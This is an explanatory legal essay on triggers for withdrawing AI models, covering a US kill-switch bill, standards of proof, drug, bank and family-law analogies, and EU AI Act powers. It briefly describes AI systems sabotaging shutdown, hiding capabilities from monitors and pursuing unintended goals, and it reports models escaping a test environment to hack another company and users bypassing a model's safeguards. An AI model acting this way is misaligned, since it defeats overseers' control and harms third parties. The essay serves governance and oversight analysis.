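# Legal triggers for withdrawing or restricting AI models, and how to prove harm that has not yet happened

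## What a legal trigger for withdrawing an AI model consists of

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company switched both off for everyone within hours.

A legal trigger is the condition that must hold before a public authority may order a developer to withdraw, suspend or restrict an AI model. It involves more than the model being dangerous. The law names a decision-maker and sets one or more grounds, which are conditions that justify an order. The decision-maker collects evidence. The standard of proof sets how confident the decision-maker must be that a ground holds, and the burden of proof sets which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter.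 The remedy is the order itself, which the same authority or a court later reviews. These parts depend on one another, so a narrowly worded ground gives a developer little protection if an official needs only a suspicion that it applies.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, is a useful example because it contains most of these parts in a few pages. It does not specify the standard or burden of proof, but American law has default rules for such gaps.

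### The decider, the ground and the evidence

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the decision. The choice of decision-maker matters because an authority can produce its own evidence about a model if it has its own testing staff. Otherwise, it has to rely on developers, outside laboratories or intelligence agencies.

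The Secretary may issue an order on determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds, and any one of them is enough:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
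- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

An occurrence counts only if it happens outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system misbehave) and other structured testing. The four conditions require quite different findings. Investigators can count deaths and dollars, though the dollar count is more open to argument. Competent engineers could read the same logs and disagree about whether a program concealed an "intention".

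Evidence is anything the decider may use to answer such questions, including logs, incident reports, test results, expert opinion and intelligence. A trigger usually comes with powers to obtain it. The bill would let the Secretary subpoena testimony and documents, and would require companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the running record of how the system behaves), but only after it receives an order. That requirement does little for the official who has to make the first finding, though it helps anyone who later audits or reviews the order.

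### The standard and the burden of proof

Evidence cannot make an official certain that a model will cause harm, so the law has to specify how sure the official must be before ordering its withdrawal. The official may withdraw a model that would not have caused the feared harm (a wrongful withdrawal) or fail to withdraw one that goes on to cause it (a missed withdrawal). For a given body of evidence, a more demanding standard makes wrongful withdrawals rarer and missed withdrawals more common.

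The lowest American legal standard relevant here is reasonable suspicion. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy sheriff checked a pickup truck's licence plate, learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck on the assumption that the owner was driving. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop, explaining that an officer needs more than a hunch but "considerably less" than proof that wrongdoing is more likely than not. Reasonable suspicion permits a brief intrusion to find out the facts. For AI, it might justify a demand for documents after a credible report that users were bypassing a model's safeguards.

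Substantial evidence requires somewhat more. It is evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion, a threshold the U.S. Supreme Court called "not high" in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019). A finding can meet it even when the opposing evidence looks stronger, because the test is only whether a reasonable person could have reached that finding. Courts use this standard mainly to review agencies' work.

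The next standard of proof is preponderance of the evidence, which Campbell and Roche (2025) define as "more likely than not" in *Supreme Court Ruling*, a law firm's note to clients. It is the ordinary standard in American civil cases because, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), it makes the two sides share the risk of error about equally.

Clear and convincing evidence is harder to supply. The claim has to be highly probable, and a slight advantage over its opposite will not do. American courts demand this before the state commits someone to a psychiatric institution against their will, ends a parent's rights over a child or takes away citizenship. (Proof beyond reasonable doubt, higher still, belongs to criminal trials.)

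It is not obvious which of these standards of proof would govern a shutdown order under the Lieu and Moran bill. Where a civil statute is silent, courts usually apply the preponderance standard. The U.S. Supreme Court has recognised exceptions where a statute or the Constitution requires more, and in rare cases where the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual. A developer could argue that switching off its main product qualifies as such action, but the precedents mostly concern personal liberty and status, and the Court has kept the preponderance standard for civil penalties and for triple damages in patent cases.

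The severity of an order does not by itself raise the standard of proof either. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the securities regulator had permanently barred a mutual fund manager from associating with any investment adviser. He argued that such a severe sanction required clear and convincing proof. The Court answered that Congress had already chosen preponderance of the evidence in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, and that courts could not override that choice. That ruling covers cases in which a statute requires the agency to decide on the record of a hearing. The AI bill requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the Secretary fines a company, including a fine of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, but it requires neither before the emergency order itself. *Steadman* therefore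 may not apply to an emergency shutdown.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose two competent laboratories test whether a model can help build a weapon, one finds real help and the other finds none, and nobody can explain the difference. The model stays available if the authority bears the burden, but is withdrawn if the developer does. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the party proposing an order, normally the agency, bears the burden unless another statute provides otherwise. Legislatures sometimes shift the burden to the regulated party. For example, an American employer who refuses overtime pay because a worker falls within an exemption has to prove the exemption. A licence requirement has a similar effect in practice, since the developer cannot proceed until it persuades the authority to permit the activity.

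### The remedy, and what an order can physically reach

Withdrawal makes a model unavailable with no set date of return. Suspension makes it unavailable for a time, usually while someone establishes the facts. Restriction keeps the model available but limits who may use it or which capabilities they may use. Statutes classify these measures differently. Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and lists these separately from milder requests to reduce a risk. The American bill would allow any action "proportionate" to the incident, from suspending a single account to shutting the system down.

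An order's practical effect can differ from its formal category. The June order formally restricted access by nationality, but at first it in effect suspended access for everyone, because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce then authorised release to certain trusted partners. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

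All of these remedies assume that someone can restrict the model or shut it off. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Users send requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse some requests, close some accounts or stop answering altogether. Every remedy on the list is therefore available, and the developer can reverse each of them.

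An order has less effect once a developer has posted a model's weights for download. It can make the developer take down the files and stop running the model for customers, and it can perhaps reach large companies that offer the same model on their own machines. But it cannot retrieve the copies on private computers, many of them abroad, and the people who hold those copies can strip out the developer's safeguards. The American bill mostly concerns hosted models. It covers companies that offer a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism" and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary could revise the definitions and would have to consider how developers make weights available.

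An authority can still act effectively after something goes wrong with a hosted model. If a model's weights are to be published, however, the authority can act with full effect only before publication, when the release cannot yet have harmed anyone. A legal ground that requires a past incident caused by the released model therefore cannot be met until it is too late for fully effective action.

### Review, and why a court asks a different question

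The bill gives a company 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not pause the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and if the Secretary does not answer in that time, the request is considered denied. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill does not specify what test the court should apply.

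Courts that review agency decisions do not normally decide the facts afresh. Suppose one testing team reports that it obtained working attack code from a model, another reports that it failed to, and the agency believes the first. Under the preponderance standard, the agency must weigh both accounts and find the first more likely. Under the substantial-evidence test, a judge reviewing the agency's order asks only whether a reasonable mind could accept the first account as adequate support for the agency's finding. The judge cannot overturn the order just because he or she would have believed the second team.

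The Administrative Procedure Act uses the phrase "substantial evidence" for both agency hearings and judicial review. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Steadman* that it means preponderance of the evidence in the provision on hearings, but a weaker test in the provision on judicial review.

*Biestek* illustrates how weak court review of an agency's factual findings can be. A former carpenter had applied for disability benefits, and an expert testified that he could still work as a bench assembler or sorter, and that the economy had 240,000 jobs of the first kind and 120,000 of the second. She had relied partly on her own private surveys and declined to hand them over. The U.S. Supreme Court held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony, and that courts must consider the whole record in each case. An agency that relied on a laboratory's confidential test of an AI model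 might hope for similar latitude, but benefits hearings are deliberately informal, and Congress could require more for a shutdown. Unless it does, a developer's protection against a mistaken finding of fact depends mostly on the agency's own procedure.

### Harm that has happened and harm that might

Observed harm is harm or misconduct that someone can prove has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, as the Washington Examiner reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An investigator can use records to establish which system got in, how it did so and what damage it caused. Lawyers could still dispute whether an escape from a test environment happened "outside" structured testing,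 as the bill requires, but the dispute would be about a past event.

Probabilistic harm has not yet occurred, so evidence can only show a chance that it will. Fear of this kind of harm motivated the June order. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that he thought made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic replied that the method found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. A test can establish that a bypass worked on a given day, but assessing the harm also requires predicting whether anyone will use the bypass to do damage and how much the model will add to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

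Ordinary standards of proof are awkward to apply to harm that has not yet happened. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack within a year. Nobody could prove that the attack is more likely than not, because it almost certainly will not happen. A government might still find that risk intolerable. To act on it, the government needs a legal ground based on the risk itself, with a risk threshold (how large a chance of how much harm is too much) that is separate from the standard of proof.

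Some legal grounds are worded in terms of risk. According to Cyber Security News, the June letter invoked an export rule that permits a licence requirement where there is an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use. This wording covers future harm, but the phrase alone does not define when a risk becomes unacceptable.

The Lieu and Moran bill, by contrast, requires an incident to have already happened. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presented it as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in a passage on the shutdown tools that companies should maintain. The bill narrows this gap by listing warning signs, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown, which an official can prove as events before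 anyone dies. This helps with systems that misbehave visibly, but not with an obedient model that would help a malicious person make a weapon.

Legislators in many fields have written lists of grounds for drastic orders, where proving any one ground is enough. The typical ground is an event that can be shown to have happened. The question for AI models is whether such a list can also cover the chance of harm that has not yet happened.

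## Statutes in which any one listed ground is enough

American drug law lets the government withdraw a medicine without proving that it hurts anyone. Section 355(e) of title 21 of the U.S. Code lists the grounds on which the Secretary of Health and Human Services, normally acting through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withdraws approval. The FDA's regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations restates the list and provides for withdrawal "if any of the following apply". Banking law and family law contain similar lists, but the three areas of law differ in what officials have to prove and in what happens once they prove it.

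### Drug approvals

The Secretary must withdraw a drug's approval, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if any one of five grounds is met. Only one ground requires proof of danger, in the form of clinical experience, tests or other scientific data showing that the drug is unsafe under the conditions of use for which the FDA approved it.

Missing proof of safety is a separate ground. The Secretary must withdraw approval of a drug if new evidence, weighed together with the old, shows that it "is not shown to be safe". Suppose the FDA approved a medicine after trials that found no liver damage, and a better blood test later reveals that those trials could not have detected it. Nobody has shown that the medicine harms livers, so the Secretary cannot find it unsafe, but could still find that its safety is no longer shown. The manufacturer had to demonstrate safety to get the approval,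 and this ground in effect applies that requirement again. Officials need new clinical experience, or tests by new methods or by methods that did not seem reasonably applicable at the time of approval, so they cannot act just because they have changed their minds about the old file.

This wording comes closer than anything else in the three lists to covering low-probability harm, because officials can satisfy it without waiting for an accident or predicting one. It would be hard to apply to AI models. A drug comes with a file of safety evidence and a label that specifies how to use it. A developer that released a general-purpose model without prior approval has no such file for new evidence to undermine, and people use the model for tasks that nobody listed. A legislature that borrowed the wording would first have to define what counts as showing that a model is safe.

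The Secretary must also withdraw a drug's approval if new information, taken with the old, leaves "a lack of substantial evidence" that the drug works, so even a harmless drug can lose it. The statute defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. This is stricter than the term's usual meaning, which the same section uses for court review.

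The other two mandatory grounds are that the company failed to file required patent information within 30 days of a written notice, and that the application contains "any untrue statement of a material fact". On its face, the false-statement ground does not require the Secretary to find that anyone lied on purpose or that the drug is unsafe. The equivalent rule for generic drugs, in the U.S. Code's *Authority to withdraw approval of abbreviated drug applications* (2023), is narrower. It applies only when the approval was "obtained, expedited, or otherwise facilitated" through bribery, fraud or a material false statement.

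Three further grounds permit withdrawal but do not require it. They cover a company that repeatedly or deliberately neglects its records or refuses inspectors access to them, a factory whose methods cannot preserve the drug's quality and purity, and a misleading label. The company gets written notice of a factory or label problem and a reasonable time to fix it. Most of the mandatory grounds, though not the late patent filing, concern whether the drug deserved approval at all. The discretionary grounds mostly involve faults that a company can correct.

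Even the mandatory grounds leave officials some discretion, because the word "shall" applies only if the Secretary "finds" that a ground exists. An official who never opens a proceeding may never make that finding. There is also a separate power to suspend approval immediately when there is an "imminent hazard".

### Failing banks

Section 1821(c)(5) of title 12 of the U.S. Code has a longer list, with thirteen grounds for putting an insured bank under a conservator, who tries to restore it to health, or a receiver, who can liquidate it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, can fill either role. The grounds include:

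- figures that a bank can calculate for itself, such as assets that are worth less than its debts
- verdicts by examiners, such as an "unsafe or unsound condition"
- forecasts, such as a finding that the bank is "likely to be unable to pay its obligations"
- misconduct, such as hiding records, wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order or committing a money-laundering offence of which a court has found the bank guilty
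- changes of status, namely the loss of deposit insurance or the bank's own consent

The numerical grounds give a bank's owners the clearest warning and leave officials the least to argue about. But they are crude, because they cover a bank whose assets fall one dollar short of its debts but not a reckless bank with healthy accounts. Officials can use the "unsafe or unsound" ground against the reckless bank, but the outcome then depends heavily on the examiner.

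The grounds based on forecasts are the most relevant to AI, because officials can act on them before the harm occurs. One covers losses that are likely to use up substantially all of a bank's capital, if the bank has no reasonable prospect of recovering without federal help. Another covers any unlawful or unsafe practice that is likely to weaken the bank. But "likely" sets a high threshold. On an ordinary reading it means a probability of about one half or more, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe would fall far below it. The threshold also stays the same however large the feared loss is. Bank supervisors can base their forecasts on detailed accounts and the history of many failed banks, but nobody has a comparable record of disasters caused by AI models.

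Congress attached different procedures to the same thirteen grounds. Under *12 USC 203*, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, may appoint a conservator without prior notice or a hearing after determining that at least one of the grounds exists. This is a one-stage design because the Comptroller needs no further finding. When the FDIC's board appoints the FDIC itself to prevent a loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, it must find both that a ground exists and that the appointment is "necessary to reduce" the loss or the risk of it.

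If a court finds a well-capitalised national bank guilty of money laundering and the Attorney General gives formal notice of the verdict, the Comptroller can appoint a conservator on that basis alone. To act on the same ground, the FDIC's board would also have to explain how the bank endangered the insurance fund. This second finding connects the bank's conduct to the harm that the statute exists to prevent.

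A drug company can contest the facts before it loses its approval, except in an emergency, whereas a bank sues afterwards, within 20 days of the Comptroller's appointment or 30 days of the FDIC's. Advance notice to a bank could set off the run on deposits that the authorities hope to avoid. An AI developer could argue that a model faces no such risk, but an authority might reply that users would rush to exploit a dangerous capability before it disappeared.

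### Parental rights

Family law makes fuller use of two stages. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the ground was "permanent neglect" under New York law. At a first hearing, the state had to prove that, for more than a year after a child entered its care, the agency had made diligent efforts to strengthen the family. It also had to prove that the parents had failed to keep in contact or plan for the child's future, despite being able to. If it proved neglect, the judge could hold a second hearing, solely about the child's best interests, to decide whether to end the parents' rights.

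The order of the questions protects the parents. A judge who could begin with the child's best interests might move the child from an adequate home to a better one. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that a state could constitutionally do this without showing that the parents were unfit. A two-stage law on AI could similarly require an official to prove something specific about the model before weighing its dangers against its uses and choosing a remedy.

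Officials in Ulster County took three children from John and Annie Santosky in 1973 and 1974, the youngest when he was three days old. The officials' first attempt to end the couple's parental rights failed for lack of proof. On the second attempt, the judge found the parents' visits to their children "at best superficial", concluded that the parents could not plan for the children's future, and ended their rights after a further hearing. By then the couple had two more children, whom the state left with them. The officials' lawyer, when asked, agreed that the parents were unfit to handle the three older children but not the two younger ones.

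New York required proof of neglect only by a preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution requires clear and convincing evidence. The majority reasoned that the parents' loss was grave and, in practice, irreversible. It also identified problems with the design of the ground. Terms such as "diligent efforts" were imprecise and left room for a judge's own values. The agency's caseworkers both investigated the family and testified against it. Because the state controlled the children's custody, it could shape the events it later offered as proof. If the state lost, it could gather more evidence and try again.

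A stricter standard seemed practical, since 35 states already used one with no apparent effect on the speed or cost of their hearings. New York already required clear and convincing proof to end parental rights for a parent's mental illness or for severe and repeated abuse. A single body of law can therefore set different standards of proof for different grounds. An AI statute could do the same, requiring stronger proof for a vague ground than for a precise one.

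Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, wanted to judge New York's procedure as a whole. He thought strict grounds, free lawyers and repeated hearings might make up for a lower standard of proof. The majority answered that such protections give a judge information, but only the standard of proof determines how confident the judge must be.

This reasoning does not give AI developers a constitutional right to the higher standard, since the majority was protecting an interest it valued above property. But its concerns about vague grounds and repeated attempts also apply to AI models. An agency that tests a model, finds nothing and tests again has the same advantage Ulster County had.

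### What a list achieves and where it fails

A developer that can read the grounds in advance knows what would put its product at risk, and can insist that an official identify a specific ground. The drug statute reinforces this by requiring every order to "state the findings upon which it is based". An official who merely distrusts a company cannot act without finding a listed fact. But this protection is only as strong as the vaguest ground on the list, because the official can choose that one.

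A list of alternative grounds can also help an order survive a court challenge. Suppose the FDA withdraws a drug both because it is unsafe and because its application contained an untrue statement, and a court then rejects the finding of danger. The FDA must still withdraw the drug because of the untrue statement. The outcome is less certain if the grounds are discretionary, because the court cannot be sure that the agency would have chosen the same remedy for the remaining ground alone, and may send the decision back.

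But legislators can list only the dangers they think of, and a case outside a closed list gets no remedy, however serious it is. In the Santosky case, the family court judge expressly refused to end the couple's rights on a "non-statutory, no-fault basis", which is how a closed list should work. The Lieu and Moran bill does not cover obedient models that help someone make a weapon. Drafters often close such gaps with a catch-all like "unsafe or unsound condition", but this gives up some of the notice that justified having a list.

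Such lists also tend to include grounds that have little to do with danger. Failing to file a patent form after notice has the same legal consequence as proof that a drug is poisoning patients. When any ground is enough, officials have an incentive to use the one that is easiest to prove. An AI statute might list both a late incident report and serious help with weapons as grounds. An agency that feared the weapons risk but could not prove it would rely on the late report to get its order, and nobody would test the claim about weapons.

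When any one listed ground is enough, the remedy can be far out of proportion to what the agency proved. This is worse when the statute makes the remedy mandatory. Giving the official discretion helps if the official is sensible, but a second stage gives more protection, because the official has to justify the remedy separately and a court can examine that justification. The Lieu and Moran bill's requirement that action be "proportionate" is a weak version of such a stage.

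Grounds based on a developer's conduct, such as making a false statement in a safety report, have some merit. The false statement has already happened, so investigators can use documents to prove it, and it may be the best available sign that the developer is hiding something worse. But it does not establish that the model is dangerous. A law that allows withdrawal on this ground alone is punishing dishonesty or protecting the reporting system, and legislators should set the penalty to suit those aims.

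### How errors add up across grounds

Each ground on a list gives an authority another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an authority examines a model that meets none of five grounds, with a 5% chance of a false finding on each. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one ground does not change the chance of a mistake on another, the authority has a 77.4% chance (0.95⁵) of making no false findings and a 22.6% chance of making at least one. If the statute requires withdrawal whenever any one ground is met, 22.6% is also the chance of a wrongful withdrawal.

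Independence is a strong assumption. If all five findings relied on the same faulty test, the errors would occur together and the chance of at least one wrong finding would stay near 5%. If no two errors occurred together, it would reach 25%. If the errors were independent, an authority would have to reduce the error rate on each ground to about 1% to keep the overall chance at 5%. Repeated attempts to prove a single ground, which concerned the Court in *Santosky*, raise the overall chance of error in the same way.

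A second stage makes a wrongful order less likely. If the decision-maker at that stage wrongly approved withdrawal in one in five cases with a false finding, the chance of a wrongful order would fall from 22.6% to about 4.5%. However, the same decision-maker would sometimes block a justified order.

Assessing each ground separately can also produce the opposite error, leaving a model on the market when it probably qualifies for withdrawal. Suppose an authority suspects a model on three grounds, and the evidence makes each of them 40% likely to be true. None meets the preponderance standard, so the model stays available. But if the grounds are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. That leaves a 78.4% chance that at least one is true, and the law requires only one.

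### Whether the law should add up doubtful grounds

Legal scholars have argued about this mostly in other settings. Harel and Porat (2009), in *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*, discussed it in the context of criminal trials. In their example, a defendant faces unrelated charges of pickpocketing and rape, each 90% likely to be true, and the court requires a 95% probability of guilt to convict. The court would acquit him of both, although the chance that he committed at least one is 99%. Harel and Porat (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilities across Offences in Criminal Law*, had already argued that convicting such a person of an unspecified offence would, under certain conditions, deter crime more efficiently.

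*Aggregation and Law* (Porat and Posner, 2012) extended the argument to contracts, accidents and public law. One of its examples closely resembles a statute in which any one ground is enough. A buyer wants to cancel a contract and can show a 40% chance that the seller committed a serious breach and a 40% chance that the seller obtained the contract by fraud. Either would entitle the buyer to cancel. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 64%, but the buyer loses because American courts do not combine the probabilities of separate claims.

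Yet the same courts routinely add up the probabilities of alternative explanations within one part of a claim. Porat and Posner describe a parked car that rolls downhill and hits someone. The driver may have failed to set the brakes, turn the wheels against the kerb or put the car in gear. A jury can find the driver at fault without deciding which, provided it is probable enough that at least one of these failures occurred. The result can therefore depend on how a statute is drafted. If it lists three defects in a model's safeguards as separate grounds, the authority must prove at least one of them individually. If it lists them as examples of a single ground, inadequate safeguards, the authority may be able to combine their probabilities.

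Combining probabilities can also favour the company. A ground often has several elements, such as conduct that the developer did not intend and deaths that the conduct caused. If each of two independent elements is 60% likely, each passes the preponderance test, but the chance that both are true is only 36%. According to Porat and Posner, it is unclear how far American courts take the combined probability into account. Similarly, in a criminal case, two independent charges that are each 95% likely would both end in conviction today, although the chance that the defendant is guilty of both is about 90%.

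One practical objection is that judges would have to estimate how far the grounds depend on one another, and their estimate can change the result. In Porat and Posner's illustration, two claims are each 40% likely, but the second drops to 20% if the first is false. The chance that at least one is true is then 52%, but it is only 40% if the claims are either both true or both false. This is a serious difficulty for AI models, where several suspicions may rest on the same logs or the same laboratory's tests. If three grounds are each 40% likely and all depend on one disputed log, the chance that at least one is true is little more than 40%.

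Another danger is that an agency could pile up weak allegations, which a long list of grounds would make easy. If ten independent allegations are each 10% likely to be true, there is a 65% chance that at least one is true. Porat and Posner concede that prosecutors might find it too easy to bring many weak charges, and that defending against them could cost more than defending against a single strong one.

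Other objections are about fairness. Harel and Porat (2009), in *Criminal Responsibility for Unspecified Offenses*, acknowledge that their proposal would apply the presumption of innocence to the accused rather than to each offence. The public also cannot tell from a verdict of "rape or larceny" what the person did. Similarly, an order against a model that rests on "one of three grounds" would give the developer no clear fault to correct, and it might breach a duty, like the one in the drug statute, to state the findings behind the order.

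Many of these concerns are about punishing individuals. Porat and Posner report that Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser would let a school dismiss a teacher after several complaints of sexual harassment, even if no single complaint was sufficient, but would not apply the same reasoning in criminal trials. An order against a product seems closer to the school's decision because it is meant to prevent harm, although it can place an enormous burden on a company and its users.

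*Aggregation and Law* leaves open what the remedy should be when a court knows that at least one claim is probably true but not which one. *Implementing Aggregation in Law* (2013), a reply in the same journal, criticised this omission and proposed a "median outcome rule" for damages. The problem is smaller when any one listed ground is enough, because every ground leads to the same remedy. It returns if the authority has to tailor its order to the ground. For example, a restriction on hacking tasks is useless if the true ground is help with biological weapons, whereas stopping the whole model deals with both.

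Porat and Posner ask at least for consistency between fields of law, and go further in suggesting that courts might add up claims whenever doing so is easy. It would seldom be easy in contested AI cases, since nobody can say with much confidence how much the grounds depend on one another. A legislature would do better to decide in advance. It could write one ground that can be met in several ways where it wants officials to combine their doubts, and separate grounds where it does not.

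These percentages describe doubt about whether a ground is true. The chances of future harm are a different quantity, and the case for adding them is much stronger. Suppose a statute permits withdrawal when the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event exceeds one in a thousand, and applies that threshold separately to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model with a 0.4-in-a-thousand chance of each would meet no ground, yet if the three are independent, its total risk is about 1.2 in a thousand, above the threshold. Adding these figures doesn't require guessing which accusation is true, because all three risks exist at once. A single ground based on the model's total risk would cover this case.

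## Withdrawal powers already in force, chiefly the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take an AI model off the market without waiting for an accident. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has enforced the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It acts through its AI Office, which has sole authority over those rules, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

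Article 93 lists the available orders but mostly leaves open which facts would justify them, unlike the American drug and banking statutes, which list such facts.

### What Article 93 requires

In the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) to:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
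- (b) put mitigation measures in place, where an official evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

Only point (b) contains a condition about evidence. On a literal reading, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can ask for a better safety filter, but it can ask the provider to withdraw the model without evaluating it first.

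This literal reading can be defended. The drafters attached an evidential condition to mitigation but left it out of the next line, which suggests the omission was deliberate. An evaluation can also take months, and a provider might publish a dangerous model's weights before it is finished.

Another reading treats withdrawal as a stronger remedy for the same problems as points (a) and (b). A measure has to be necessary for some purpose, and the only purposes the neighbouring articles mention are making providers comply and dealing with systemic risk. The Commission would then need at least a serious and substantiated concern, as it does for mitigation, to order a model withdrawn because of systemic risk. This reading is more persuasive, because it would be strange for weaker evidence to support a harsher order.

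It leaves an awkward gap, however. Point (a) covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It omits Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a provider skipped its risk assessment and the AI Office had not yet evaluated the model, neither (a) nor (b) would apply. The Commission could fine the provider and, on the literal reading, request withdrawal, but it could not use either point to request the missing assessment.

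A stricter interpretation would allow withdrawal only when milder measures have failed or plainly would fail. Article 93 does not rank its measures, so this interpretation depends on the word "necessary" and on proportionality, a general principle of EU law. A measure is proportionate only if it can achieve its aim, no adequate alternative is less burdensome, and its burden does not outweigh its benefit.

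Proportionality would restrain the Commission considerably in some cases. If testers found that a hosted model helped users design pathogens, the Commission would have to explain why the provider could not block those requests or limit them to verified laboratories. This would be easier to explain for a model with downloadable weights, because users can remove such safeguards. Weak evidence also makes a heavy burden harder to justify. But proportionality does not specify how confident officials must be or how large the risk must be, so developers can learn from Article 93 what the Commission might demand but not what would lead it to do so.

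### Harm that is only foreseeable

A risk can count as systemic under the Act before anyone has been hurt. The original 2024 wording of the European Commission's *Article 3* requires the risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and users that depend on the models.

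*Recital 110* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives examples of such effects, including major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. Because "reasonably foreseeable" effects are enough, the Commission can act against a model that would obey a user's request for help making a weapon. The Lieu and Moran bill would not cover that case.

The Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass-casualty attack can count. But the Act sets no risk threshold, so a provider and the Commission could agree on that estimate and still disagree about whether it amounted to a systemic risk with a significant impact. "Reasonably foreseeable" is vague too. It could cover any attack that experts can describe in detail, or only those they consider realistic.

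The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities works as a limited test of marginal risk. If older and weaker models already give the same help, the provider can argue that the danger does not come from the new model's advanced capabilities. Pointing to a rival's equally advanced model would be a weaker defence, because the definition covers the risks of advanced models as a group. Under this test, Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June, that other public models could find the same software flaws, would have depended on how advanced those models were.

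### From an alert to an order

The process can begin with the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".

Suspicion is a low standard, similar to the one that lets an American police officer stop a truck. The words "concrete identifiable" exclude alerts based only on general unease about powerful models. The panel could send an alert if it had seen a particular model explain a difficult step in making a nerve agent. It must describe the facts and give its reasons.

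An alert allows the Commission to use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". Under this wording, suspicion alone seems to justify an inquiry but not a withdrawal. The AI Office can also begin an inquiry without an alert.

The European Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a model provider is complying with the AI Act. *Article 91* of the Act requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Because the power concerns compliance, officials who want to know about a danger need to connect their questions to a legal duty, such as the duty to assess systemic risks.

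If a provider's answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* of the AI Act also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, even if it has not first found the provider's information insufficient. In both cases the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission may appoint outside experts.

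In July, the European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Officials can demand access to a model's weights and the computers that host it, and can inspect and alter the system's state while they use it. Their access can match any level the provider gives its own employees. They may also require the provider to turn off logging of their tests, which makes it harder for the company to learn what they are looking for. An outside expert's independence depends partly on any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

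These powers let the Commission produce its own evidence instead of relying on a developer's account, but it may not have enough staff to use them fully. The evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that small can run a focused test for a known danger, but it would struggle to examine several companies' newest models for everything that might go wrong.

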